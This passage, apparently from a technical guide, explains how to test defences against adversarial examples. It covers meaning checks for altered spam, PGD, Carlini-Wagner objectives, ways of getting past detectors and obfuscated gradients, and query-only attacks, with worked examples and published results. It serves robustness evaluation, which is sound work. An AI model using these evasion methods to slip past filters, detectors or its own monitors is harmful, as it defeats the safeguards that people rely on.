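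The results also depend on what the judges are asked. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the 2019 paper that introduced TextFooler, two people judged whether each altered sentence was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Morris and colleagues asked a clearer question, but on average only about five of their ten judges chose the same point on the scale.

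Looking natural is a separate requirement from keeping the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people assessed more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks, and identified 60.3% of the altered ones as computer-altered. The paper concludes that existing attacks are ineffective where people interact with the system. That conclusion is too broad for spam, since an oddly worded offer may still find buyers, but this rate of detection is a serious problem for an attacker who needs to avoid suspicion.

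### Automatic checks of meaning

Human judges are too slow for a search that tries thousands of candidates, so many attacks use cosine similarity instead. A language model turns the original text and the altered text into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), for example, suggests requiring an altered spam message to have a similarity to the original above a value such as 0.9.

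Cosine similarity can miss a complete reversal of meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check that flagged a rewritten instruction as changed in meaning if its similarity to the original was below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The highest-scoring edit reached 0.9997. A reversal often changes one word, whereas a faithful rewording may change most of the words, so a measure sensitive to wording can score the reversal as closer to the original.

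Frias worked alone with small sets of examples. Some embedding models did better. The two best of nine set-ups ranked a rewording above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time when both shared similar amounts of wording with the original. *Sentence Smith* (2025) reports evidence of the same weakness. Replacing a word with its opposite misled embedding models in about 31% of cases, and negating a statement misled them in about 29%.

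A stricter check counts two texts as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The sale ends on Monday at noon" entails "The sale ends on Monday", but the reverse is false because the shorter sentence omits the time.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) used a language model to make this check. Their attacks reworded questions to make a second model give answers unsupported by the document it was given. The attacks that replaced individual words used cosine similarity during the search because it took little compute, but every final result had to pass the two-way entailment check. On the open-source models, these attacks succeeded on at most 27% of the questions that a model had originally answered correctly.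 An attack that used language models to rephrase whole questions reached 61% in one case. The low success rates for word replacement are therefore due to the limits of that method as well as the strictness of the constraint.

Entailment checks make mistakes too. In *D-Judge* (2026), people reviewed 100 rewritten answers and agreed with 90.0% of the entailment check's acceptances, compared with 88.3% of those based on cosine similarity. Frias found that an entailment model that did well on one set of examples did little better than chance on a separately written set. An automatic check can reduce the work for human judges but cannot replace them. The graders that decide whether a language model's output is harmful raise a similar problem.

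### Checking the constraint in a test

Suppose an attack gets 400 of the imaginary company's 500 spam messages past the filter. Before the attack, the tester should have written down a specific question about meaning, such as whether a reader could still understand the offer and follow the link. Requiring the original and altered messages to entail each other would be too strict here, because padding a message adds content. The altered message only needs to entail the original offer and contain the working link.

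An automatic checker then applies these conditions to all 400 messages. The tester should first try it on offers whose meaning is reversed by a single changed word, and on faithful rewordings that share few words with the original. Success on nearly identical text proves little, which is why *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording text, reports the amount of change alongside a language model's judgements of whether the meaning is kept. The final checker should differ from any the attack used during its search, because the search may have found inputs that exploit that checker's mistakes.

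Say the checker accepts 250 messages and rejects 150. The tester draws a random sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected messages and mixes in some unaltered messages and some deliberately broken ones. At least two people judge each message without seeing the checker's verdict. They find that 80 of the accepted messages and 10 of the rejected ones are valid. The estimated number of valid successes is then

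250 × (80 / 100) + 150 × (10 / 50) = 230

The attack success rate is 230 out of 500, or 46%, rather than the 80% given by the raw count. The denominator is still all 500 attempted messages, because leaving out the failures would inflate the result. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls a figure corrected by human judgement the "real" attack success rate.

The judges' agreement needs checking as well. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

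kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 90 of 100 messages and each calls 80 valid, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.69. If each instead calls 95 valid, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is about −0.05, because the judges never agree that a message is invalid. When two people reviewed 150 of Sharma and colleagues' examples, their kappas with the automatic judge of meaning were 0.68 and 0.64, which indicates useful but imperfect agreement.

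High agreement doesn't itself show that the inputs are valid, because judges can agree that a message has lost its meaning. The tester should therefore report kappa and the share of valid inputs separately. For 300 rewritten texts, *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 among three judges and describes at least 92% of the rewrites as "fluent and topically faithful". But a text can stay on topic while reversing its claim, so these figures don't show whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

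If a changed message gets past the filter but no longer means the same thing, the filter might still miss a version that keeps the meaning. The tester should resume the search on such messages with the meaning constraint built into the attack objective.

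## Turning a defence into one quantity to minimise

A program that searches for adversarial examples needs a way to tell which of two candidate inputs is closer to succeeding. The attack objective is a number that the program computes for each candidate and tries to make as small as possible. For a plain spam filter the score itself will do. Many defences have several parts, and the tester has to combine their outputs into one number. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call this choice the key component of any adaptive attack. (Much of the literature describes attacks as maximising a loss, which is the same as minimising its negative.)

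### A linear example

Take a filter with three features that flags an input when its score is 0 or more:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1

An input with features (1, 0.2, 0.4) scores 1.0, so the filter flags it. Suppose the threat model lets the attacker move each feature by up to 0.3 in either direction. Each feature adds to the score separately, so the attacker can treat them one at a time, lowering the two with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight. The score falls by

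0.3 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.05

and ends at −0.05, just low enough to get through. No permitted change does better, because every feature already contributes the largest drop it can. With a budget of 0.28 the lowest possible score would be 0.02, and the same short calculation would be a certificate for this input.

| Attack | New features | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.00 | Flagged |
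| Lower every feature by 0.3 | (0.7, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.55 | Flagged |
| Best change within 0.3 | (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 | Gets through |
| Best change with the third feature frozen | (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.10 | Flagged |

Lowering every feature by 0.3 is a small fixed attack set. Whoever chose it had not looked at the weights, so it moves the second feature the wrong way, and a tester who tried only this would report that the filter had withstood attack. The last row adds a meaning constraint. If the third feature records something the attacker needs, such as a working link, the attacker can't change it and the filter does withstand attack.

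### Projected gradient descent

Against a neural network, whose gradient varies from input to input, the usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack image classifiers and to train more resistant ones. With an L-infinity budget of ε and a step size of α, it works as follows:

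1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack objective at the current input.
3. Move every feature by α in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, reset it to the limit, and keep pixel values within their valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, keeping any input that succeeds along the way.

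In one line, steps 2 to 4 are

next input = Project [current input − α × sign(gradient of the objective)]

On the linear filter with a step of 0.1, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.65, then 0.30, then −0.05, where it stops because the projection undoes every further move. An attacker could also take a single step of the full 0.3, which is called the fast gradient sign method. It finds the best attack on a linear classifier but is often weak against a neural network, because the gradient at the starting point may differ from the gradient elsewhere in the permitted region. For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

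The projection can also enforce simple constraints on meaning. If it resets the third feature to 0.4 after every step, the search on the linear filter stops at 0.10, as it should. A constraint that a program can only check, such as whether one message entails another, has no such easy projection, so the search has to discard candidates that fail or add a penalty for failure to the objective.

PGD can stop at a point where every small step makes the objective worse, even though a better point exists further away. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, using both ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD. The final points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much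 better, though they accepted that isolated, much better points might exist. The result supports trying PGD first, but a different kind of defence could still make PGD stop early.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the lowest objective within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. They looked for the smallest change that makes a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label t:

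minimise the distance from x to x′, provided that the classifier labels x′ as t and x′ is a valid image

Gradient descent can't work with the condition on the label, because the label stays the same and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a smooth quantity, f, that shows how far the classifier is from answering t. An image classifier computes one score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Their f is

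f(x′) = max [highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ]

This is negative when t is ahead. The floor of −κ means that once t leads by κ, the attack gains nothing from making the classifier still more confident. The full attack minimises

(L2 distance from x to x′)² + c × f(x′)

where c sets how much the label matters compared with the size of the change.

The linear filter shows what c does. It has one score, so f is the larger of the score and −κ, with κ set to 0.05 here. With c at 0.2, the best trade-off is a small change that leaves the score at 0.475, so the filter still flags the input. Once c reaches 0.4, the best trade-off is to change the features by −0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, which brings the score to −0.05. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, because when c is large, gradient descent moves quickly towards the target label without keeping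 the distance small.

This change has an L2 length of 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the best change in the table. But it moves the first feature by 0.4, which exceeds the L-infinity limit of 0.3. An attack that minimises one distance can therefore look weak in a test that measures another. Tramèr and colleagues found this mismatch in one of the papers they examined.

The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner handle this by searching over an unrestricted variable v for each pixel and setting the pixel to (tanh(v) + 1) / 2, which always lies in that range. After the search, they round each pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store. Rounding can undo a very small change, so they count an attack as successful only if it still works afterwards.

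### Why the choice of objective matters

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST cases. Two versions differed only in whether they compared logits or probabilities, which the network computes from the logits in its last step. With randomly chosen target labels, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept the pixels in range. Cross-entropy, a standard training loss that earlier attacks had favoured, also always succeeded but needed changes 20% to 27% larger than the logit version.

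Probabilities make a poor objective because they are almost flat when a classifier is confident. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 20 higher, the other class has a probability of about 2 in a billion. When the attacker cuts that lead to 18, the logit objective falls by a tenth, but the probability rises only to about 15 in a billion. For one of the poorer objectives, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end.

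This mattered for defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one and makes the second network more confident. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the logit-based attack succeeded on every image. For randomly chosen targets, distillation raised the average L2 change this attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so it made the images somewhat harder to attack, but much less so than the 0.5% had suggested.

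### Attacking a classifier and a detector together

When a detector screens the inputs to a classifier, the attacker has to get past both. Let s be the amount by which the classifier's score exceeds its threshold and d the same for the detector. The input gets through only if both are negative. Minimising their sum can lead the attacker to choose an input that fails over one that gets through.

| Input | s | d | Sum | Larger of the two | Result |
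|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +1 | −2 | +1 | The detector catches it |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Gets through |

The sum ranks A above B. A search that minimises it may keep lowering the classifier's score after the classifier is fooled, while the detector still catches the input. The larger of s and d is negative exactly when both are, so it is a consistent objective, one for which a lower value always means a stronger attack.

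Taking the larger value has a cost. At each step the gradient comes from only one part of the defence, and the search may swing between the two. An alternative is to stop rewarding each part once it has passed by a small margin m:

max(s + m, 0) + max(d + m, 0)

This is zero only when both parts pass by at least m. With m = 0.1, input A scores 1.1 and input B scores 0.

Consistency is separate from how easy an objective is to minimise. Comparing probabilities is consistent, since the attack succeeds exactly when the target class is ahead, but gradient descent makes little progress on it. The sum of s and d may be easy to minimise but still produce an input that the detector catches. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attack with an inconsistent objective may fail even with a perfect optimiser, so running the search for longer won't necessarily help.

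### Ten detectors for adversarial images

Carlini and Wagner tested this approach in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, on ten detectors from seven papers. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, always aimed for a chosen wrong label, and set no limit on the size of the change to the image. Without a limit, an attack should nearly always succeed eventually, so the success rate is less useful than how much larger the change has to be when the detector is present.

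Three of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial images. One retrained the classifier with an extra class for them, and here the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the retrained network was enough. The other two kept a separate detector, whose own logit is positive when it considers an image adversarial. For these, Carlini and Wagner built a combined classifier with an eleventh class:

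logit of the "adversarial" class = (1 + detector's logit) × highest logit among the ten ordinary classes

Suppose the target class has the highest ordinary logit, 5. If the detector's logit is 0.2, the eleventh class has the highest logit overall, 6, so the attack has to continue. If the detector's logit is −0.2, the eleventh class's logit is only 4, and the image passes as the target class. The standard attack can then treat the classifier and detector as a single network. This works only if the highest ordinary logit is positive, since multiplying a negative one would reverse the comparison.

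Three more defences used principal component analysis, which describes an image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. The first checked for unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced its success on MNIST to the borders of the pictures, which are almost always black in real digits and slightly lighter in typical adversarial ones. An attacker can avoid detection by changing only the early patterns. The second defence gave the classifier only those early patterns. Keeping 25 of them made a simple network nearly three times harder to fool than the same network with all 784, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than either. The third looked for adversarial images in the network's inner layers and failed even against attacks that had not been adapted to it. On MNIST, its first stage caught 62% of adversarial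 images while flagging 37% of normal ones.

Two detectors compared statistical distributions. One compared whole sets of images and could not tell 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from real ones. The other, based on kernel density, checked how close an image's internal features were to those of training images with the same label. For this one the attack objective had an additional term:

max [−log(density) − e, 0]

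The constant e is the median value of −log(density) on the training images, so the term vanishes once the adversarial image looks at least as typical as half of them. The attack first found an image that fooled the classifier alone, then minimised the combined objective starting from that image.

The last two defences altered the computation. One blurred the image first, and the attack treated the blur as the network's first layer. The other ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first tried the eleventh-class method, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The measure of variation was computed from probabilities, so again there was no good value of c. They then dropped that measure from the objective and instead looked for an image to which each of several fixed copies of the network would give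 the target label, since variation is low when all the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped at the first attempt would have greatly overestimated the defence's security.

The table gives the MNIST results for the detectors with the fullest figures. Without a defence, the average L2 change was 2.05.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Average change with full knowledge | Attacker without the parameters |
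|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Caught 98.5% | 2.26 | 98% success |
| Separate network | Caught 98% | 2.31 | Same as for the extra class |
| Kernel density | Effective | 3.81 | Success with the same size of change |
| Random switching | Caught 75% | 3.68 | 90% success, or 98% with a change of 4.23 |
| Blurring | Stopped 80% | No increase | Not reported |

The networks that were best at catching an unaware attacker increased the change an informed attacker needed by only about 10%. The kernel density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even against an unaware attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical than the originals. Random switching did best on CIFAR-10, raising the necessary change about fivefold to 1.1, but people still couldn't see the difference. Five of the ten defences gave no extra robustness against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only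 on simple images.

Seven of the ten defences had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. They found one detector network very hard to train, and their best version caught 81% of adversarial images while flagging 28% of normal ones. The rebuilding may partly explain why this detector did poorly against an attacker unaware of it. It is less likely to explain the full-knowledge results, which follow the same pattern across very different designs.

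### Thirteen defences already tested by their developers

In 2017 almost no paper tested its defence with an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly all did, and Tramèr and colleagues asked whether those tests were good enough. They picked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and reported on every one. They got past all thirteen, although several kept some of their robustness. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The study shows that a developer's own adaptive test, even one that has passed peer review, is often too weak. It can't show what share of published defences would fail, because the thirteen are not a random sample.

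Most of the successful attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried. One detector accepted an image only if random noise left the classifier's answer unchanged and an attack could quickly change it. Its developers had tested it with an attack that combined four terms in one objective, with a single weight. Tramèr and colleagues made a confidently misclassified image and moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0% and the detector caught none of the attack images.

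Several developers had attacked only part of their own defence. One defence compressed each image before classifying it, but its developers had tested it on adversarial images made for a classifier without compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in their attack, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended network.

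In other cases one part of the defence mattered far more than the rest. A defence built on generative models, which learn to reconstruct images, calculated each class's score from four terms, only one of which differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%, and most of the resulting images also got past an additional detector that the attack had not targeted.

Another useful method is to imitate an ordinary input. A detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% looked for logits that changed abnormally under noise. The new attack picked a normal image of another class and minimised

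(L2 distance between the logits of x′ and the logits of the normal image)²

An image whose logits match those of a normal image is likely to pass any test based on logits. The detector caught 17% of these images. When Tramèr and colleagues also made the logits match under added noise, it caught none.

The rule that an attack's objective should be consistent with the defence isn't absolute. Inconsistency is a reason to doubt an attack that failed, but it doesn't invalidate one that succeeded. For example, one defence took a majority vote of three networks, and the researchers' first attack minimised an objective based on the average of the three. This objective was inconsistent because the attacker needs only two of the votes, while the average also rewards work on the third. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%, so the researchers saw no need for a better objective.

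### A defence with a flawed attack objective

Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defences, asymmetrical adversarial training, to withstand attack. It has one detector for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each detector learns to give high scores to images of its own class and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them. In one version, an ordinary classifier first picks a class, and the defence rejects the image if that class's detector scores it too low.

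The developers' adaptive attack had two stages. It altered the image until the classifier gave a wrong answer, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. The second stage can raise the wrong detector's score. Suppose the image shows a cat, the classifier now answers "dog", and the defence accepts that answer only if the dog detector scores at least 0. If the dog detector gives −2 and the truck detector gives +1, the attack will keep raising the truck score while the defence rejects the image because the dog score is too low.

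Tramèr and colleagues fixed the target class in advance. For "dog", their attack first makes the classifier answer "dog" by a small margin and then raises the dog detector's score. It takes 100 PGD steps, repeats the process for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result. The "larger of the two" rule gives a single objective for the same task:

max [highest logit among the other classes − dog logit, detector threshold − dog detector's score]

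With an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and the defence rejecting 5% of normal images, robust accuracy fell to 11%, from the 30% measured with the developers' attack.

The second version has no separate classifier. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but this doesn't change the answer if all ten scores rise equally. With the new objective, the attack raised the target class's score relative to the others until it was the highest, then raised it further to avoid rejection. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than a single network can reach with ordinary adversarial training.

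A stronger attack might lower both figures. Tramèr and colleagues thought a large further drop unlikely, because doubling the number of steps and starting from ten random points reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple, and nothing in its design seemed likely to disrupt gradients.

### A defence with an unfinished search

The other defence, ensemble diversity, had a suitable objective from the start. It trains several networks together, rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes and averages their probabilities. Its developers hoped that an image that fooled one network wouldn't fool the others. They reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1.

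The ensemble's designers had tried many attacks, but three of the main ones were close relatives of PGD, and each took only ten steps of a tenth of the budget. Ten such steps can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range only as far as the middle. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD from a random start had done worse than almost the same attack from the original image, which suggested that the search was stopping too soon. They also thought it unlikely that the ensemble was really better than a leading adversarially trained network, which it had beaten by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02.

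They used the developers' own code and trained networks and improved the search one change at a time.

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference. An attack by Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and others completed the break. Unlike PGD, it starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers until it is close enough to the original. This attack wasn't available when the developers first published their defence, but PGD was. If they had run PGD with larger steps, more steps and three attempts per image, they would have measured a robust accuracy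 of 7%.

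## Searching when the defence gives no usable gradient

Taking larger and more numerous steps broke the ensemble because its gradients were usable, but this doesn't work against a defence whose gradient is zero or points the wrong way. This problem is called gradient masking, and it stops gradient attacks without removing the errors those attacks would otherwise find. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the defence's design, rather than from what the network happened to learn in training. They found three causes of obfuscated gradients and developed a method for dealing with each.

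### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is one that doesn't exist or is wrong, often because the defence includes an operation such as rounding. Suppose a filter rounds its input x to the nearest 0.1, doubles the result and subtracts 1 to get a score, and flags any input that scores 0 or more. An input of 0.62 rounds to 0.6 and scores 0.2. Moving x to 0.61 or 0.63 doesn't change the score, so the true gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

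Software computes a neural network's gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs from the input to the score. The backward pass returns from the score to the input, multiplying together the rates of change of all the operations on the way. Rounding contributes a zero, which wipes out everything else. Athalye and colleagues keep the real rounding on the forward pass but treat it on the backward pass as if it left the input unchanged. They call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier that follows it, then

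gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

In the example, the approximate gradient is 2, so the attacker lowers x. Each step has size 0.1.

| Steps taken | x | Rounded x | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Flagged |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.0 | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Gets through |

The forward pass has to stay exact. An attacker who ignored the rounding on both passes might stop at 0.46, expecting a score of −0.08, but the filter would round 0.46 to 0.5 and flag the input. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both passes either failed completely or worked far less well than using it only on the backward pass.

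Some operations change the input too much for this shortcut, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual slope on the backward pass. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, while the developers' own attack had left it at 50%.

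### Random gradients

If a defence makes a fresh random choice for each input, the gradient from one draw may differ greatly from the gradient from the next. Suppose that raising a feature by 1 raises the score by 3 on half the draws and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average slope is 1, so an attacker who wants a lower score should lower the feature, but the slope from a single draw has the wrong sign half the time. The average slope over ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

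This averaging method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. If t is a random transformation of the input, then

gradient of [average over t of f(t(x))] = average over t of [gradient of f(t(x))]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side at every step from a few new draws of the random choices. The usual threat model allows this because the attacker knows their distribution.

Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off parts of the network at random. Its developers had tested it only with a single-step attack. Another defence randomly resizes each image to between 299 and 330 pixels across and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its developers attacked a small fixed selection of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack on a much larger selection "computationally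 impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at each step instead of trying them all, and accuracy fell to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong on all ten of ten draws.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A third group of defences puts the input through a long computation before classifying it, for example a loop that adjusts an image to look more natural. The gradient through a loop is a product with one factor per step. If 50 steps each multiply the gradient by 0.5, it shrinks to less than a trillionth of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million.

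The remedy is reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable. If g is the loop, the attacker looks for a smooth function h whose outputs the loop would leave alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then adjusts z using the gradient of f(h(z)), which doesn't involve the loop. For example, suppose a defence moves every point on a page to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. Points of the form (cos z, sin z) are already on the circle, so the defence doesn't move them, and the attacker can ignore it and search over the angle z.

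Defense-GAN works in a similar way on handwritten digits. It has a generator, G, that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and it replaces each input with the closest picture that G can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched directly among G's pictures, minimising

(L2 distance from G(z) to x)² + c × f(G(z))

where f is lower when the classifier is closer to making a mistake. The search always succeeded, with changes about one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier required. However, these pictures would fool only a perfect version of Defense-GAN. The real program finds the closest picture imperfectly, so it altered the adversarial pictures slightly and spoiled the attack. BPDA then succeeded against the real program on 45% of images. Reparameterisation had shown that the idea behind the defence was unsound, but it didn't break the defence as built.

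### Nine defences from one conference

These attacks come from a case study by Athalye and colleagues, who examined all nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The L2 figures are averages per pixel.

| Defence | Cause of obfuscation | Dataset | Largest change | Accuracy under attack |
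|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
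| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they studied had obfuscated gradients. They count six of those as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The other two defences, whose claims survived, both train the network on adversarial examples. The study covered every eligible paper, so the count doesn't depend on choosing easy targets.

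Local intrinsic dimensionality, one of the six, measures how an input sits among its neighbours. It was not meant as a defence, but its developers suggested that it could help detect adversarial images. Their own adaptive attack never succeeded, because gradient descent could not minimise the detector term. Athalye and colleagues did better by ignoring the detector and making images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

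Some of the defences performed better when combined with adversarial training, but the improvement came from the training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had scored 80% in its developers' tests. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The developers had trained the network against their own weaker attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one. PixelDefend added nothing to a network that already had adversarial training.

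### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker can also query the defence and use its outputs instead of its gradients. An outsider who lacks the weights has to work this way. A tester with full access can do the same on a private copy, as a check on attacks that use gradients.

If the defence reports scores, the attacker can nudge the input in m random directions, u₁ to uₘ, and see how the attack objective J changes:

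estimated gradient = average over i of [(J(x + μuᵢ) − J(x)) / μ] × uᵢ

A query attack can get past the rounding filter without BPDA if its step size μ is large enough. Raising x from 0.62 by 0.01 leaves the score at 0.2, so the estimated slope is zero, the same as the true gradient. Raising x by 0.1 instead lifts the score to 0.4, which gives an estimated slope of 2.

Random search is simpler still. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the objective falls. The Square attack does this with square patches of an image. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, ran it on undefended classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries per image. It succeeded on more than 99% of images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Successful attacks took an average of 112 queries on CIFAR-10 and 134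 on ImageNet.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

Many services return only a decision. Small changes to an input usually leave that decision unchanged, so the attacker has to search near the boundary where it changes.

The linear filter from the PGD example shows one way to search without a gradient. The filter's score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1, and the input (1, 0.2, 0.4) scores 1.0. The attacker chooses whether to move each feature up or down, then moves all three by the same distance r. A binary search finds the smallest r at which the message gets through.

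| Direction of each feature | Score after a move of r | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Down, down, down | 1 − 1.5r | 0.67 |
| Up, down, down | 1 + 2.5r | Never reached |
| Down, up, down | 1 − 3.5r | 0.29 |
| Down, up, up | 1 − 2.5r | 0.40 |

Starting from the first row, the attacker reverses one feature at a time and keeps a reversal only if it shortens the distance. This leads to the third row, which is within the limit of 0.3. Without ever seeing a score, the attacker has found the same direction that an attacker with the weights would choose.

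An image has too many pixel values to try reversing the change to each one separately, so an existing method called RayS starts with large blocks and moves on to smaller ones. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts RayS for targeted attacks, where the difficulty is finding any direction that leads to the chosen label. It takes a picture that the classifier already gives that label, makes rotated, cropped, recoloured and noisy copies, and uses each copy to suggest a direction, which it tests with one query. The table compares the results with those for the Square attack, all on undefended classifiers.

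| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Dataset | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 99.4% | 112 |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | ImageNet | 1,000 | 99.5% | 134 |
| GuidedRay | Label | A chosen label | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81.0% | 1,628 |
| GuidedRay | Label | A chosen label | ImageNet | 5,000 | 40.2% | 1,169 |

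The gap between the two attacks is partly due to GuidedRay's harder goal, and the perturbation budgets also differ. But *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a similar gap in general, with strong attacks that use scores needing dozens of queries and attacks that use labels needing thousands.

Average query counts can mislead when they cover only successful attacks. GuidedRay's average is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but it excludes the 60% of ImageNet attacks that used all 5,000 queries and failed. Counting each failure as 5,000 queries gives an average of about 3,460 queries per image on ImageNet and 2,270 on CIFAR-10. A reviewer should therefore read the average together with the success rate and the query limit.

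Some classifiers remain hard to fool with label-only attacks. GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training.

### Transferring attacks from a substitute

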